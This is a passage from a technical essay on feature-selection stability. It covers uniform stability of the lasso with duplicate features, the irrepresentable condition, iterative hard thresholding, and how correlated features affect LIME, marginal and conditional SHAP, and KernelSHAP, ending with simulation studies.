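where $a_i$ is the column of values of feature $i$. In words, some optimal solution never gives weight to both of two identical features.

The theorem also requires the algorithm's ranking of candidate solutions to meet certain conditions. If two solutions both ignore a feature, changing that feature's values must not alter which of them ranks higher. Adding an example that a solution predicts perfectly must not lower that solution's rank. Adding a feature that is always zero, or renaming the features, must not change the ranking. Any algorithm that meets these conditions and identifies redundant features has a β at least as large as the trivial bound. Xu's list of such algorithms includes the lasso, subset selection with a penalty on the number of features, and a support vector machine with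 an absolute-value penalty.

The elastic net can be sparse in the usual sense without meeting this definition. With a large enough lasso penalty it sets most weights to zero, but it gives duplicate features equal weights, so it doesn't identify redundant features. It is also uniformly stable. Bousquet and Elisseeff's argument for ridge regression needs a squared penalty and still works when another convex penalty is added, so the same bound holds with the elastic net's ridge parameter in place of λ.

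A method that produces dense models can also fail to be uniformly stable. One example is deleting exact duplicate columns, as many people do when cleaning data, and then running ridge regression. In the small case above, with 1,000 examples, this method puts a weight of 0.77 on copy 1. Adding an example with values (1, 0) and outcome 0 makes the columns differ, so the method keeps both and gives each a weight of about 0.43. The squared error on that example falls from 0.59 to 0.19. The instability comes from discarding one of two duplicates and has little to do with the number of zero weights.

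### Does the proof depend on ties?

In step 4 of the lasso proof, the lasso has several equally good solutions, and the proof picks the one that does worst on the removed example, (0, 1). Real software returns only one solution. If it always breaks ties in favor of copy 1, it returns (0.7, 0) without that example and almost the same weights with it, and the loss on that example doesn't change.

That rule fails if the adversary puts the extra example on the other copy, with values (1, 0). Without the example in the training set, the software returns the weights (0.7, 0), which have a squared error of 0.49 on the example. With it, every optimal solution puts all the weight on copy 2, and the error is zero. Splitting ties evenly doesn't help much. Whatever the rule, the two weights add up to 0.7, so at least one is 0.35 or more. The squared error on an extra example on that copy is at least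 0.12 when the training set lacks the example and zero when it contains it.

One exception to the theorem remains, but it depends on the features being exact copies. Xu notes that averaging models trained on random subsets of $k$ of the $n$ examples gives a β equal to $k/n$ times the algorithm's β at $k$ examples. If every lasso fit in the average breaks ties in favour of copy 1, the averaged model gives non-zero weight to only one of the two copies, yet its β shrinks as $n$ grows for fixed $k$. The theorem does not apply because this fixed preference violates its condition about renaming features. If the copies differ slightly, the fits will select different copies on different subsets, and the average will usually include both.

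Exact duplicates are a more serious restriction than ties, because most correlated features aren't identical. The table shows what happens in the small case when feature 2 has a correlation of ρ with feature 1, the outcome still equals feature 1, and there are 1,000 examples plus the extra one with values (1, 0) and outcome 0. (The first row uses the rule that prefers copy 1.)

| ρ | Lasso weights without the extra example | Lasso weights with it | Squared error on it, without and with |
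|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.70, 0) | (0, 0.70) | 0.49, 0 |
| 0.9999 | (0.70, 0) | (0.14, 0.56) | 0.49, 0.02 |
| 0.999 | (0.70, 0) | (0.57, 0.13) | 0.49, 0.32 |
| 0.99 | (0.70, 0) | (0.70, 0) | 0.490, 0.489 |

The features don't have to be exactly tied, but they must be extremely close. One example adds a term of order 1/n to the equations that determine the weights, and it can change which feature the lasso selects only if 1 − ρ and the difference between the features' correlations with the outcome are no larger than about 1/n. With 1,000 examples, the features' correlation must be at least roughly 0.999. Income and the debt-to-income ratio in the lending example are far less correlated than that. The theorem still holds because uniform stability covers every data set, and for any $n$ the adversary can find features that are close enough.

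A bootstrap sample, by contrast, changes many examples at once. The earlier calculation showed that at ρ = 0.99, where this single example has no effect, ordinary sampling noise often switches the lasso from one predictor to the other. The theorem therefore can't explain the switching that analysts see in practice. That switching also comes from the flat direction of the loss, but it has to be shown separately.

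### Worst-case loss and average loss

The jump of 0.49 occurs at a point where the two copies disagree. If the copies were height in inches and height in centimetres, such a point would be a recording error. The copies agree in every other example, so the weights $(0.7, 0)$ and $(0, 0.7)$ give identical predictions there. If one in 1,001 points in the population is like the extra example, a squared error of 0.49 on those points adds about 0.0005 to the average loss.

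The lasso can therefore predict well without being uniformly stable. Xu and colleagues also prove that its expected squared error converges to that of the best linear predictor when the number of features is fixed, the examples are drawn independently from one distribution with bounded values, and the penalty goes to zero slowly enough. If the two copies disagree in some fixed share of cases, a large sample contains many such cases, and the lasso learns from them which copy predicts better. If the copies never disagree, it doesn't matter which one the lasso keeps. The adversary in the stability proof avoids both situations by choosing a new data set for every $n$, always with exactly one case of disagreement.

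Uniform stability is thus not necessary for good prediction. It is also not sufficient, because it only limits the gap between training loss and loss on new data. An algorithm that always returns the same poor model has β = 0. A guarantee on that gap doesn't require uniform stability either, as one of Bousquet and Elisseeff's examples shows. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels a case by a vote among the $k$ most similar training cases, has no useful uniform stability when they measure the absolute error of its vote share. But they also define hypothesis stability, which averages the change in loss over training sets and test points. For the classifier's error rate, this is at most $\frac{4}{n}\sqrt{k/2\pi}$, or 0.004 with five neighbours and 1,000 examples. Hypothesis stability also gives a guarantee on unseen data, although a weaker one. When the loss is plain classification error,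 almost no algorithm has useful uniform stability. The loss is always 0 or 1, so β must be too, and it is 0 only if the algorithm always returns the same classifier.

The lasso even has a worst-case guarantee of its own. Xu and colleagues show that it solves a robust regression problem, in which an adversary may shift each feature's column of training values by a vector of length up to $c$:

$$\min_w\;\max_{\|\delta_j\|\le c}\;\|y-(X+\Delta)w\| \;=\; \min_w\;\|y-Xw\|+c\sum_j|w_j|$$

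Here $\Delta$ is the matrix with columns $\delta_j$. The right-hand side is the lasso with the square root of the total squared error in place of the squared error, which gives the same solutions after a change of λ. This robustness is compatible with the instability theorem because it concerns how badly one fixed set of weights can fit when the features are slightly wrong. It doesn't limit how far the weights can move after refitting to the altered data.

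Uniform stability also does not guarantee that the selected set is stable. After a tiny change in the data, a weak feature can enter or leave an elastic-net model with a weight so small that the loss barely changes. Showing that a method reports the same genes after such a change requires a different kind of theorem.

### When the lasso selects the same features

A method that finds the right set in every large sample also finds the same set in every large sample. Conditions for recovering the true features are therefore also conditions for a stable selection. For the lasso, Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, identified the one that matters, the irrepresentable condition, and showed that it is almost necessary as well as sufficient. Let $X_S$ hold the features with non-zero true coefficients $\beta_S$, and let $X_{S^c}$ hold the rest. In its strict form, the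 condition is

$$\left\|X_{S^c}^\top X_S\,(X_S^\top X_S)^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_S)\right\|_\infty<1$$

Checking the condition involves regressing each irrelevant feature on the relevant ones, multiplying each regression coefficient by the sign of the corresponding true effect, and adding the products. The sum must lie between −1 and 1 for every irrelevant feature.

The example with two uncorrelated relevant predictors and a third correlated at 0.7 with both fails this test because 0.7 + 0.7 = 1.4. If one of the two true effects were negative, the total would be 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 and the lasso could select the right predictors. When the condition fails, the coefficients can still converge to the right values while the set of selected predictors stays wrong. With true coefficients of 1, 1 and 0 and unlimited data, the lasso gives 0.85, 0.85 and 0.20 at λ = 0.01, and 0.985, 0.985 and 0.02 at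 λ = 0.001. As λ approaches zero, the third weight does too, but it stays above zero.

High correlation alone doesn't violate the condition. If only one feature matters and an irrelevant one has a correlation of 0.99 with it, the total is 0.99, only 0.01 below the limit, and with enough data the lasso picks the right feature. The condition doesn't help when both features matter equally, because both then belong to the true set.

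The irrepresentable condition describes what happens as the sample grows. For a given finite data set, Smith and Thakurta (2013), in *Differentially Private Feature Selection via Stability Arguments*, proved conditions under which the lasso selects exactly the same features after any $k$ examples are added or removed. They studied this because differential privacy requires that an algorithm's output hardly depend on any one person's data. Their proof refits the lasso to the altered data using only the originally selected features, then shows that no excluded feature would improve the fit enough to justify its penalty.

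Smith and Thakurta's theorem requires the total in the irrepresentable condition to stay below 1/4 instead of 1. It also requires limited noise, true coefficients that are clearly different from zero, and relevant features that aren't near-duplicates of each other. As Smith and Thakurta write, these stronger assumptions let the theorem bypass the impossibility result, because the assumptions exclude the duplicated columns on which that proof depends. But the assumptions also exclude most of the cases that worry Liu and colleagues. For example, the theorem doesn't cover an irrelevant feature with a correlation of 0.3 to the only relevant one. Smith and Thakurta show that the conditions usually hold for random data, but the features in that data are independent.

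Correlation among the relevant features is allowed, at a steep price. The smallest non-zero coefficient must exceed

$$\frac{16\sigma}{\Psi}\sqrt{\frac{s\ln p}{n}}$$

where σ measures the noise, $s$ is the number of relevant features out of $p$, and Ψ is at most 1 − ρ if two relevant features have a correlation of ρ. The theorem also caps the coefficients, so this threshold must be below one half. With two relevant features among 100 and σ = 0.5, that takes more than 9,400 examples at ρ = 0.5 and more than 23 million at ρ = 0.99. These are sufficient conditions and probably very loose. The earlier rough calculation for ρ = 0.99 needed only about 1,100 examples, although it assumed random sampling, while Smith and Thakurta allow an adversary to choose the changes.

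They also give a test that doesn't require knowing the true coefficients. It checks four quantities: how far the excluded features are from entering, how close the selected features are to duplicating one another, how far the smallest selected weight is from zero, and how far the largest is from its cap. If all four clear their thresholds and the penalty is large enough, the selected set is certain to survive the stated number of changes. For the first quantity, the excluded features' correlations with the model's residual must be below half the penalty. The worked example fails this condition by a wide margin, because the dropped predictor had a value of 0.295 and half the penalty was 0.15.

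### A sparse method with guarantees on unseen data

Computing best-subset selection exactly is generally infeasible with many features, so people often approximate it with iterative hard thresholding. This algorithm starts with all weights at zero, takes a gradient step to reduce the training loss, keeps the $k$ largest weights, sets the others to zero, and repeats. In *Stability and Risk Bounds of Iterative Hard Thresholding*, Yuan and Li (2022) used uniform stability to bound the algorithm's loss on new data, which seems at first to contradict the no-go theorem.

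They see the difficulty clearly. A dense model always uses every feature, so its selected set can't change, while the stability of iterative hard thresholding depends heavily on whether it keeps selecting the same features. They get around this in two ways. One is to fix a set of $k$ features, for which the problem is an ordinary dense regression with good uniform stability, and then require the bound to hold for all possible sets at once. To make this work they add a small ridge penalty, of order $1/\sqrt n$, inside the proof, and then show that the bound very probably carries over to the algorithm without it. The selected set may change as much as it likes, because every set it could change to has its own guarantee. The resulting bound on the excess loss over the best sparse model is, up to constants and the uncertainty in the sample,

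$$\sqrt{\frac{k\,\log n\,\log(ep/k)}{n}}$$

The other way is to assume that the selection is stable when the algorithm runs on the expected loss of the whole population instead of a sample. Yuan and Li show that with enough data the selection from a sample is then very probably stable too, and the bound improves to $\sqrt{\log n/n}$. For 10 features out of 1,000, this is about 7.5 times smaller than the bound without a stability assumption.

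Neither result conflicts with the theorem of Xu and colleagues, since both concern average loss on new data and hold with high probability, while uniform stability must hold for every data set and every point. Neither helps an analyst who has near-duplicate features and wants to select the same ones every time. The bound that covers all feature sets at once holds however much the selected set changes, and the better bound assumes the stability that is in doubt. If two features are exact duplicates, the first gradient step gives both the same weight. If only one of the $k$ places is left, the algorithm chooses between them arbitrarily, however much data there is.

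## How correlated features affect LIME and SHAP

Iterative hard thresholding, the lasso and best-subset selection choose features while fitting a model. LIME and SHAP explain a model that is already trained, so correlated features affect them differently. The model may have put all its weight on one of several nearly identical features, and a faithful explanation has to reflect that. Both methods also query the model at artificial inputs, which can break the correlation between features, for example by pairing a tall person's height with a short person's thigh bone length.

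### LIME and the lasso inside it

Ribeiro and colleagues explain a prediction in five steps.

1. Draw synthetic inputs around the original one. For a text, this means deleting words at random.
2. Query the model at each synthetic input.
3. Weight the synthetic inputs so that those closer to the original count more.
4. Run the lasso on the weighted data, relaxing the penalty until $k$ features have non-zero coefficients.
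5. Refit a linear model to those $k$ features by least squares and report its coefficients.

LIME could share the lasso's trouble with correlated features because of step 4. That step fits the lasso to the synthetic inputs, not the training data, so the risk depends on whether the synthetic features are correlated.

LIME's software for tables samples each feature separately, without accounting for correlations between them. By default, according to LIME's documentation, it sorts each numerical feature into quartiles and fits its linear model to ones and zeros, where 1 means that a synthetic value falls in the same quartile as the original value. In the source code, LIME draws a quartile for each column based only on how often each quartile occurs in the training data, then picks a number within that quartile so that it can query the model. According to the tutorial, LIME needs the training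 set to compute statistics on each column. If a user turns the quartiles off, LIME draws each feature independently from a normal distribution, centred on the feature's mean unless the user asks for it to be centred on the input.

Two normally distributed features with a correlation of 0.99 fall in the same quartile for about 88% of real cases, but only 25% of the time in LIME's sample. The distance weights don't restore the correlation, because each weight is a product of one factor per feature. By default, they also favor points near the input only loosely. A synthetic point in a different quartile from the input on every feature still gets about 41% of the input's weight.

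The current software also doesn't use the lasso unless the user chooses it. With six features or fewer in the explanation, it adds one feature at a time (forward selection). With more, including the default of ten, it fits a linear model to all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. It then refits with ridge regression. The R version follows the same rule, according to R-universe's *Package 'lime'*. Research papers often describe LIME differently. Zhou and colleagues write that the lasso is often its default solver, and Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, describe a ridge regression with a lasso penalty added. Results obtained with the lasso option may therefore not apply to analysts who use the default settings.

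### What LIME does with two near-copies

The lasso switches between near-copies of a feature because the loss is nearly flat in one direction, which happens only when columns in the regression are nearly identical. With LIME's default of 5,000 synthetic points, the chance correlation between two columns is typically about 0.014, so LIME's own regression is close to the uncorrelated case even with the lasso option.

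In the worked example with ρ = 0.99, the lasso gave the coefficients (0.50, 0) before a tiny change in the data and (0, 0.50) after it. With practically any random seed, LIME selects predictor 1 to explain the first model and predictor 2 to explain the second. LIME reproduces the model's instability here without adding any of its own.

LIME can have more trouble with a dense model. Suppose the two predictors are equally useful, so that ridge regression gives each a coefficient of 0.347, and the user wants a single feature. LIME's choice then depends on the scatter of the synthetic points, so a new seed picks the other predictor about half the time. Drawing more points doesn't help, and Zhou and colleagues suggest capping the number so that their algorithm doesn't run for too long in this case. If the ridge coefficients are 0.363 and 0.331, a rough calculation suggests that 5,000 points are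 enough for LIME to pick predictor 1 nearly every time. But after the small change in the data that reverses the coefficients, it picks predictor 2 nearly every time. Because the explanation is limited to one feature, a shift of 0.03 in the coefficients changes it completely.

LIME's use of quartiles is another source of instability, which is easy to notice with near-copies. For a linear model, LIME's weight for a feature is roughly its coefficient times the difference between the feature's average inside the input's quartile and its average outside. Ragodos and colleagues report a similar, more general result: each weight is proportional to the model's partial derivative, with a different constant for each feature. Suppose the ridge coefficients are equal and a person's height and thigh-bone length are 0.70 and 0.65 standard deviations above average. The top quartile starts at 0.67, so height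 falls in the top quartile and thigh-bone length in the one below, and height gets about four times the weight. With a correlation of 0.99, near-copies fall on different sides of a quartile boundary for about 12% of inputs.

Correlation therefore affects LIME mostly through the model and the points at which LIME queries it. The query points matter because models that agree on real data can disagree elsewhere. The predictions $0.5x_1$ and $0.5x_2$ typically differ by 0.071 on the real data, but by 0.71, ten times as much, when the two features are independent, as they are in LIME's sample. For a forest or a neural network, predictions for a tall person with a short thigh bone are extrapolations that the training data do little to determine.

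A LIME explanation limited to $k$ features can change abruptly, whichever selector produces it, but the lasso's erratic choice between correlated columns mostly doesn't arise inside LIME. The usual claim that LIME inherits the lasso's instability is therefore only partly right.

### Marginal and conditional SHAP

SHAP's definition contains no limit on the number of features. For a model with $p$ features, the score of feature $i$ is

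$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(p-|S|-1)!}{p!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

where $F$ is the set of all features and $v(S)$ is the expected prediction given only the features in $S$. The fraction is the share of all orderings in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. The score is therefore the average change in the expected prediction when feature $i$ joins, over every order in which the features could arrive.

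The two versions of SHAP fill in the missing features differently:

$$v_{\text{marg}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S,X_{\bar S})\big],\qquad v_{\text{cond}}(S)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid X_S=x_S\big]$$

Here $x_S$ holds the known values and $X_{\bar S}$ the missing features. Marginal SHAP fills in the missing features from randomly chosen cases, even if their values don't fit the known ones. Conditional SHAP averages only over cases that share the known values. Marginal SHAP still breaks fewer correlations than LIME. If height is known, for example, marginal SHAP can take thigh-bone length and shoe size from the same person, which keeps the correlation between them, while LIME draws all three separately.

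For a linear model, marginal SHAP is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean, $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$, whatever the correlation. It copies whatever the fit did. Conditional SHAP needs to know how the features are distributed. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, derive it for linear models with normally distributed features. For two standardised features, their method gives

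$$\phi_1=\beta_1x_1+\frac{\rho}{2}\,(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2)$$

and the same formula with the indices exchanged for $\phi_2$.

Suppose both predictors equal 1, one standard deviation above average, and the model is the lasso fit $0.5x_1$ with ρ = 0.99. The model predicts 0.5 here, compared with an average prediction of 0. Under marginal SHAP, predictor 1 gets the whole 0.5 in either order, so the scores are (0.50, 0). Under conditional SHAP, predictor 1 averages 0.99 when predictor 2 equals 1, so the expected prediction given predictor 2 is 0.495. If predictor 2 is added first, it gets 0.495 and predictor 1 gets the remaining 0.005. If predictor 1 is added first, it gets 0.5 and predictor 2 gets nothing. Averaging the two orders gives scores of (0.2525, 0.2475).

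The table shows the same input for the other fits from the worked example, before and after the two correlations with the outcome swap values.

| Fit | Marginal SHAP before | Marginal SHAP after | Conditional SHAP before | Conditional SHAP after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least squares | (0.90, −0.10) | (−0.10, 0.90) | (0.405, 0.395) | (0.395, 0.405) |
| Best subset of one | (0.80, 0) | (0, 0.80) | (0.404, 0.396) | (0.396, 0.404) |
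| Lasso | (0.50, 0) | (0, 0.50) | (0.2525, 0.2475) | (0.2475, 0.2525) |
| Ridge regression | (0.363, 0.331) | (0.331, 0.363) | (0.347, 0.347) | (0.347, 0.347) |

Marginal SHAP explanations are exactly as stable as the coefficients. Conditional SHAP scores hardly change even for least squares, whose coefficients change sign. However, the conditional scores don't show the negative coefficient. Predictor 2 gets a score of 0.395 although the model multiplies it by −0.10.

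The ranking is less stable. When both inputs are 1, the two conditional scores differ by $(1-\rho)(\beta_1-\beta_2)$. A high correlation shrinks this difference but doesn't change its sign, so the ranking reverses whenever the order of the coefficients does. This is true even for ridge regression, where the scores differ only in the fourth decimal place.

At most other inputs, the order of the two scores depends more on the person's feature values than on which lasso fit is used. If predictor 1 is 1 and predictor 2 is 0.85, the conditional SHAP scores are (0.290, 0.210) for the first fit and (0.248, 0.178) for the second, so predictor 1 has the larger score both times. For normally distributed features, when the lasso switches from one predictor to the other, the predictor with the larger absolute score changes for about 9% of inputs with conditional SHAP and for every input with marginal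 SHAP. But people often rank features for a whole data set by their average absolute score. That average is 0.205 for the predictor in the lasso model and 0.197 for the other one, so the overall ranking reverses with conditional SHAP too. Caraker and colleagues likewise conclude that switching to conditional SHAP doesn't prevent reversals when features have equal causal effects.

### How far the scores can move

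The stability of the conditional scores extends beyond this example. Let $h$ be the difference between any two models' predictions. Conditional SHAP is linear in the model, so the change in each feature's score is an average of terms of the form $\mathbb{E}[h\mid X_{S\cup\{i\}}]-\mathbb{E}[h\mid X_S]$. Conditioning on more features can only recover variation already in $h$, so each term's root-mean-square over the data is at most that of $h$. A conditional score therefore typically changes no more than the predictions do.

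In the example, switching from one lasso fit to the other changes the predictions by 0.071, each conditional SHAP score by 0.036, and each marginal SHAP score by 0.50. The lasso's fitted values can be stable even when its selected set is not, so conditional SHAP can give stable scores for an unstable lasso model, although the scores are no longer sparse.

*Stability theory of game-theoretic group feature explanations for machine learning models* (2021) works out a case in which two predictors become more and more alike. A family of models then converges to the same predictions on the data. The models' conditional Shapley values also converge, but their marginal Shapley values remain different. Unlike conditional SHAP, marginal SHAP has no guarantee that small changes in the predictions on real data produce small changes in its scores.

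If two models' predictions differ by at most ε at every input the explainer queries, then every $v(S)$ differs by at most ε and every SHAP score by at most 2ε. Conditional SHAP queries only realistic inputs, but marginal SHAP also queries mismatched combinations of feature values, where the two lasso fits typically differ by 0.71.

Lin, Covert and Lee (2023), in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, prove upper bounds on how much the scores from removal-based methods can change when the model or the input changes. They also find that scores are more robust when the model has better Lipschitz regularity, meaning a tighter limit on how fast its output can change with the input. In a linear model, this limit depends on the size of the coefficients. Raising predictor 1 by 0.1 moves its marginal score by 0.09 with the least-squares fit and by 0.036 with the ridge fit. Smoothness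 doesn't protect against retraining, though, because the models $0.5x_1$ and $0.5x_2$ are equally smooth but their marginal explanations give all the credit to different predictors.

*Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) requires that the scores of two features converge as the features become redundant, and argues that exact Shapley values don't meet this requirement in general. Marginal SHAP fails it in the example, because the lasso fit gets (0.50, 0) however close ρ comes to 1. Conditional SHAP meets it there, with both scores approaching 0.25. But conditional SHAP scores can jump as the input changes, because the conditional expectation can jump if the data contain repeated values, or if an analyst bins the data or estimates the expectation from a finite background sample. The scores change continuously with the input if the model is smooth and the conditional density is continuous.

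### True to the model or true to the data

Conditional SHAP is more stable, but that doesn't settle which version to use, because the two measure different things. Researchers disagree about which one should be called SHAP.

Aas, Jullum and Løland (2019), in *Explaining individual predictions when features are dependent*, treat the conditional version as the true one. They warn that assuming independent features can give very wrong explanations even for a simple linear model, and they extend Kernel SHAP, a general-purpose algorithm for estimating SHAP values, to dependent features. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that such extensions are unnecessary because the marginal version, which Lundberg and Lee offered as an approximation, is the right definition. For the lasso fit, Aas and colleagues would therefore regard (0.50,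 0) as the error, while Janzing and colleagues would regard (0.2525, 0.2475) as the error.

Janzing and colleagues' main example has two binary features that always agree, each equal to 1 half the time, and a model that returns the first and ignores the second. When both are 1, the prediction is one half above average. Marginal SHAP gives the whole half to the first feature. Conditional SHAP gives a quarter to each, so it credits a feature that the model doesn't use. This is consistent with the rule that Shapley values give zero to a player who contributes nothing, because the rule applies to $v$, not to the model. Under the conditional definition, the second feature contributes to $v$ because it is evidence about the first.

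The uniqueness theorem doesn't settle which Shapley attribution to use. It shows that there is one fair way to divide a given value function $v$, but the analyst has to choose $v$. *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out that several different attribution methods can produce Shapley values, including some that retrain the model on every subset of the features.

Janzing and colleagues defend the marginal choice on causal grounds. They argue that an explanation should show what happens to the output if someone changes an input to the algorithm. Setting one input doesn't change the others, even if the corresponding features are linked in the world, so the average has to ignore the correlation. This requires no knowledge of what causes what outside the computer.

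I find their numerical evidence weaker than the argument would suggest it needs to be.

Their tests use linear models on simulated data and smartphone movement records, and measure how far each version of SHAP is from $\beta_i(x_i-\mu_i)$. Because this is the formula for marginal SHAP in a linear model, the marginal version was certain to be closest. The tests therefore show how much the two versions differ, but they can't establish which is right.

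The main objection to marginal SHAP is that it evaluates the model at inputs that are very unlikely to occur. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) illustrates this with two correlated features, where many of the points used in marginal averaging lie far from the training data. This does no harm for a linear model, because its coefficients are the same everywhere. But the explanation of a flexible model may depend on behaviour that nobody has tested and that no real case will trigger.

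Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal SHAP, which is "true to the model", and conditional SHAP, which is "true to the data", depends on the purpose. In their lending example for marginal SHAP, they trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loans, ranked each applicant's features by SHAP score, and replaced up to ten of them, in that order, with their average values. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. As with Janzing and colleagues' tests, this result follows from the definition, because in a linear model, setting a feature to its mean changes the output by exactly its marginal score.

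The test also assumes that an applicant can change one feature and leave the rest alone. But when someone's income rises, their debt-to-income ratio usually falls. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes a third version of Shapley values for such cases. It credits a feature with its total effect on the prediction and separates its direct effect from its effect through other features. This requires at least some knowledge of which features cause which, so *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) describes the marginal and conditional versions as more practical.

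To illustrate the "true to the data" case, Chen and colleagues used real gene-activity measurements from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response from 40 of 1,000 genes. They fitted a lasso and ranked the genes by average absolute SHAP score. Conditional SHAP recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal SHAP because it credited genes that the lasso had passed over in favour of a correlated gene. Marginal SHAP on an elastic net worked about as well, and tuning and fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas estimating the conditional scores took six hours on a laptop. For a researcher who wants stable credit across a group of genes, fitting a model that shares weight among them seems more sensible than fitting one that doesn't and correcting the explanation afterwards.

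Conditional SHAP also depends on which features the analyst includes in the explanation, even if the model is fixed. Chen and colleagues predicted death within five years for 25,535 people from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. When they added body mass index to the explanation but not to the model, it received credit and the scores of the other features fell. In the worked example, if the analyst adds a third near-copy that the lasso model also ignores, with the same correlation of 0.99 and the same value of 1, the conditional scores become about (0.169, 0.165, 0.165). Predictor 1 loses a third of its score, although neither the model nor the input has changed. Liu and colleagues object to this effect, called dilution, in tree ensembles.

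*Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) raises this as one of two main objections to conditional SHAP. The other is that an exact calculation with $d$ features requires $2^d$ distributions, more than a billion for 30 features, so analysts have to approximate. Approximation brings back some of the instability. In simulations by Chen and colleagues, sampled estimates of conditional scores varied more from run to run as the correlation rose, but didn't vary at all for independent features.

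Crediting features that a model doesn't use can help reveal hidden dependence. A lender may leave a protected characteristic out of a model that still relies on it through correlated features, and conditional SHAP would give that characteristic a non-zero score. Chen and colleagues note that a simple correlation analysis can also find such proxies. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) computes both versions of SHAP on four prediction tasks from US census data, using SHAP's software for linear models, and still describes the choice between them in Chen and colleagues' terms.

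SHAP and LIME explain the model, but many readers use them to draw conclusions about the data. In a review of 150 business papers that used either method, Ragodos and colleagues found that 42% did this. In their simulations with linear relationships, the explanations often failed to match the true effects, even when the features were independent. Correlated features were one of several causes. Another is that a SHAP score depends on both the coefficient and the feature's distance from its mean, so a feature with a large effect scores zero for anyone with an average value.

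The lending and gene examples call for different kinds of stability. A rejected applicant needs to know what this model did, and marginal SHAP values show that for a linear model. If the values change when the lender retrains, the model itself has changed, and a conditional score that hides the change would be less informative. A biologist who wants to know which genes carry information about the outcome does not need to know which of several correlated genes the lasso kept, so for this purpose the changes in marginal SHAP values between fits are noise.

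### The lasso step in KernelSHAP software

The contrast between sparse LIME and dense SHAP also depends on the software. Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP estimates SHAP values with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's. Each row of the regression is a subset of the features, its columns record which features are present, and its outcome is the model's average prediction with the missing features filled in. A subset of $s$ out of $M$ features gets the weight

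$$\frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

Lundberg and Lee prove that this weighting recovers the Shapley values, and that the regression must have no penalty on complexity.

According to its documentation, the main SHAP software package selects features in its KernelExplainer with a "debiased lasso", which uses the lasso to choose features and then estimates their scores without the shrinkage. Since version 0.47.0, it has kept up to ten features by default, the same limit as LIME's default. With 100 features, at least 90 therefore get a score of exactly zero. Because the scores still add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, the features that are kept receive the credit for the rest.

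The earlier default applied the lasso only if the algorithm had evaluated less than 20% of the possible subsets. With the standard number of evaluations, that happened when there were 14 or more features. The same analysis can therefore give dense or sparse scores depending on the package version. KernelExplainer also fills in missing features from a background data set, so it estimates marginal SHAP.

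As in LIME, the lasso here is fit to columns that record only whether each feature is present, not to the correlated training data. These columns look the same whether two features have a correlation of 0 or 0.99. When the model gives two near-copies similar scores and only one of the ten places is left, the random choice of subsets decides which copy gets a score and which gets zero.

Other implementations differ. Seldon's *KernelSHAP* documents another Python version, which has several penalties and an option to turn them off. RDocumentation's *kernelshap* describes an R package that by default computes exact values for up to eight features and combines exact calculation with sampling for more. A paper that reports stable or unstable "SHAP values" from a kernel method is hard to interpret unless it names the package, version and penalty setting.

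## Simulated data with a known answer

The two-predictor example shows that the lasso can switch between near-copies. Simulation can show how often that happens with a hundred features and whether it leads to wrong answers, because the researcher writes the rule that generates the outcome and so knows which features are relevant. The researcher can also raise the correlation among features step by step and count errors and instability separately. Separate counts are useful because a method that returns the same wrong features from every sample is perfectly stable, while one that picks a different one of ten equally relevant features each time is very unstable but never selects an irrelevant feature.

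These simulations mostly leave out ridge regression and compare methods that drop features, because ridge never sets a coefficient to zero. In the 1,000 bootstrap samples of *Stability and interpretability of penalized logistic regression models*, it therefore "selects" its leading predictors nearly every time.

### The lasso and the elastic net as correlation rises

Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown simulated 2,000 cases in two classes with 100 features. Fifty relevant features average 1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the remaining fifty are noise. Within a class, every pair of relevant features has the same correlation ρ. They fitted logistic regression with a lasso penalty to 100 bootstrap samples and chose λ in two ways, for fit alone and for fit and stability together. The table shows the errors for each λ on 1,000 fresh cases.

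| ρ | Tuned for fit: relevant features missed | Tuned for fit: irrelevant features selected | Tuned for both: relevant features missed | Tuned for both: irrelevant features selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 19 | 14 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 26 | 0 | 26 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 38 | 12 | 39 | 0 |

Tuning for stability removed the irrelevant features with almost no loss of fit. At ρ = 0.3, for example, raising λ from 0.0051 to 0.0187 increased the stability of the selected set to 0.63. But tuning did not recover the missing relevant features, and the highest stability at any λ fell as the correlation rose.

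Missing so many features barely increases the error because of the means and correlations in the design. At ρ = 0.8, the best possible classifier is wrong in 15.9% of cases with one relevant feature, 13.4% with twelve, and 13.2% with all fifty. Almost any twelve relevant features work about equally well, so the data give the lasso little basis for choosing one set of twelve over another.

The elastic net did much better at ρ = 0.8, but only with the right tuning. With a 95% ridge penalty, its stability was 0.34 when Nogueira and colleagues tuned λ for fit alone and 0.98 when they tuned it for both fit and stability. The error rate was 14% either way. The stable version kept about 50 features, and these were the relevant ones in nearly every sample. That suits the biologist who wants the whole group of genes, but not the hospital that wants to order few tests.

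### Best-subset selection

Breiman and Tibshirani both criticised best-subset selection as unstable, and recent simulations have given conflicting results on how badly it handles correlated features. *Variable selection in linear regression models* (Hanke, Dijkstra and colleagues, 2023) compared it with forward selection, the lasso and the elastic net in 270 simulated settings, with 100 repetitions of each. Ten features were relevant, all with a coefficient of 1. The study scored each method by F1, which combines the share of selected features that are relevant with the share of relevant features that are selected. It tuned each method to get its best F1 score, which is possible only when the relevant features are known.

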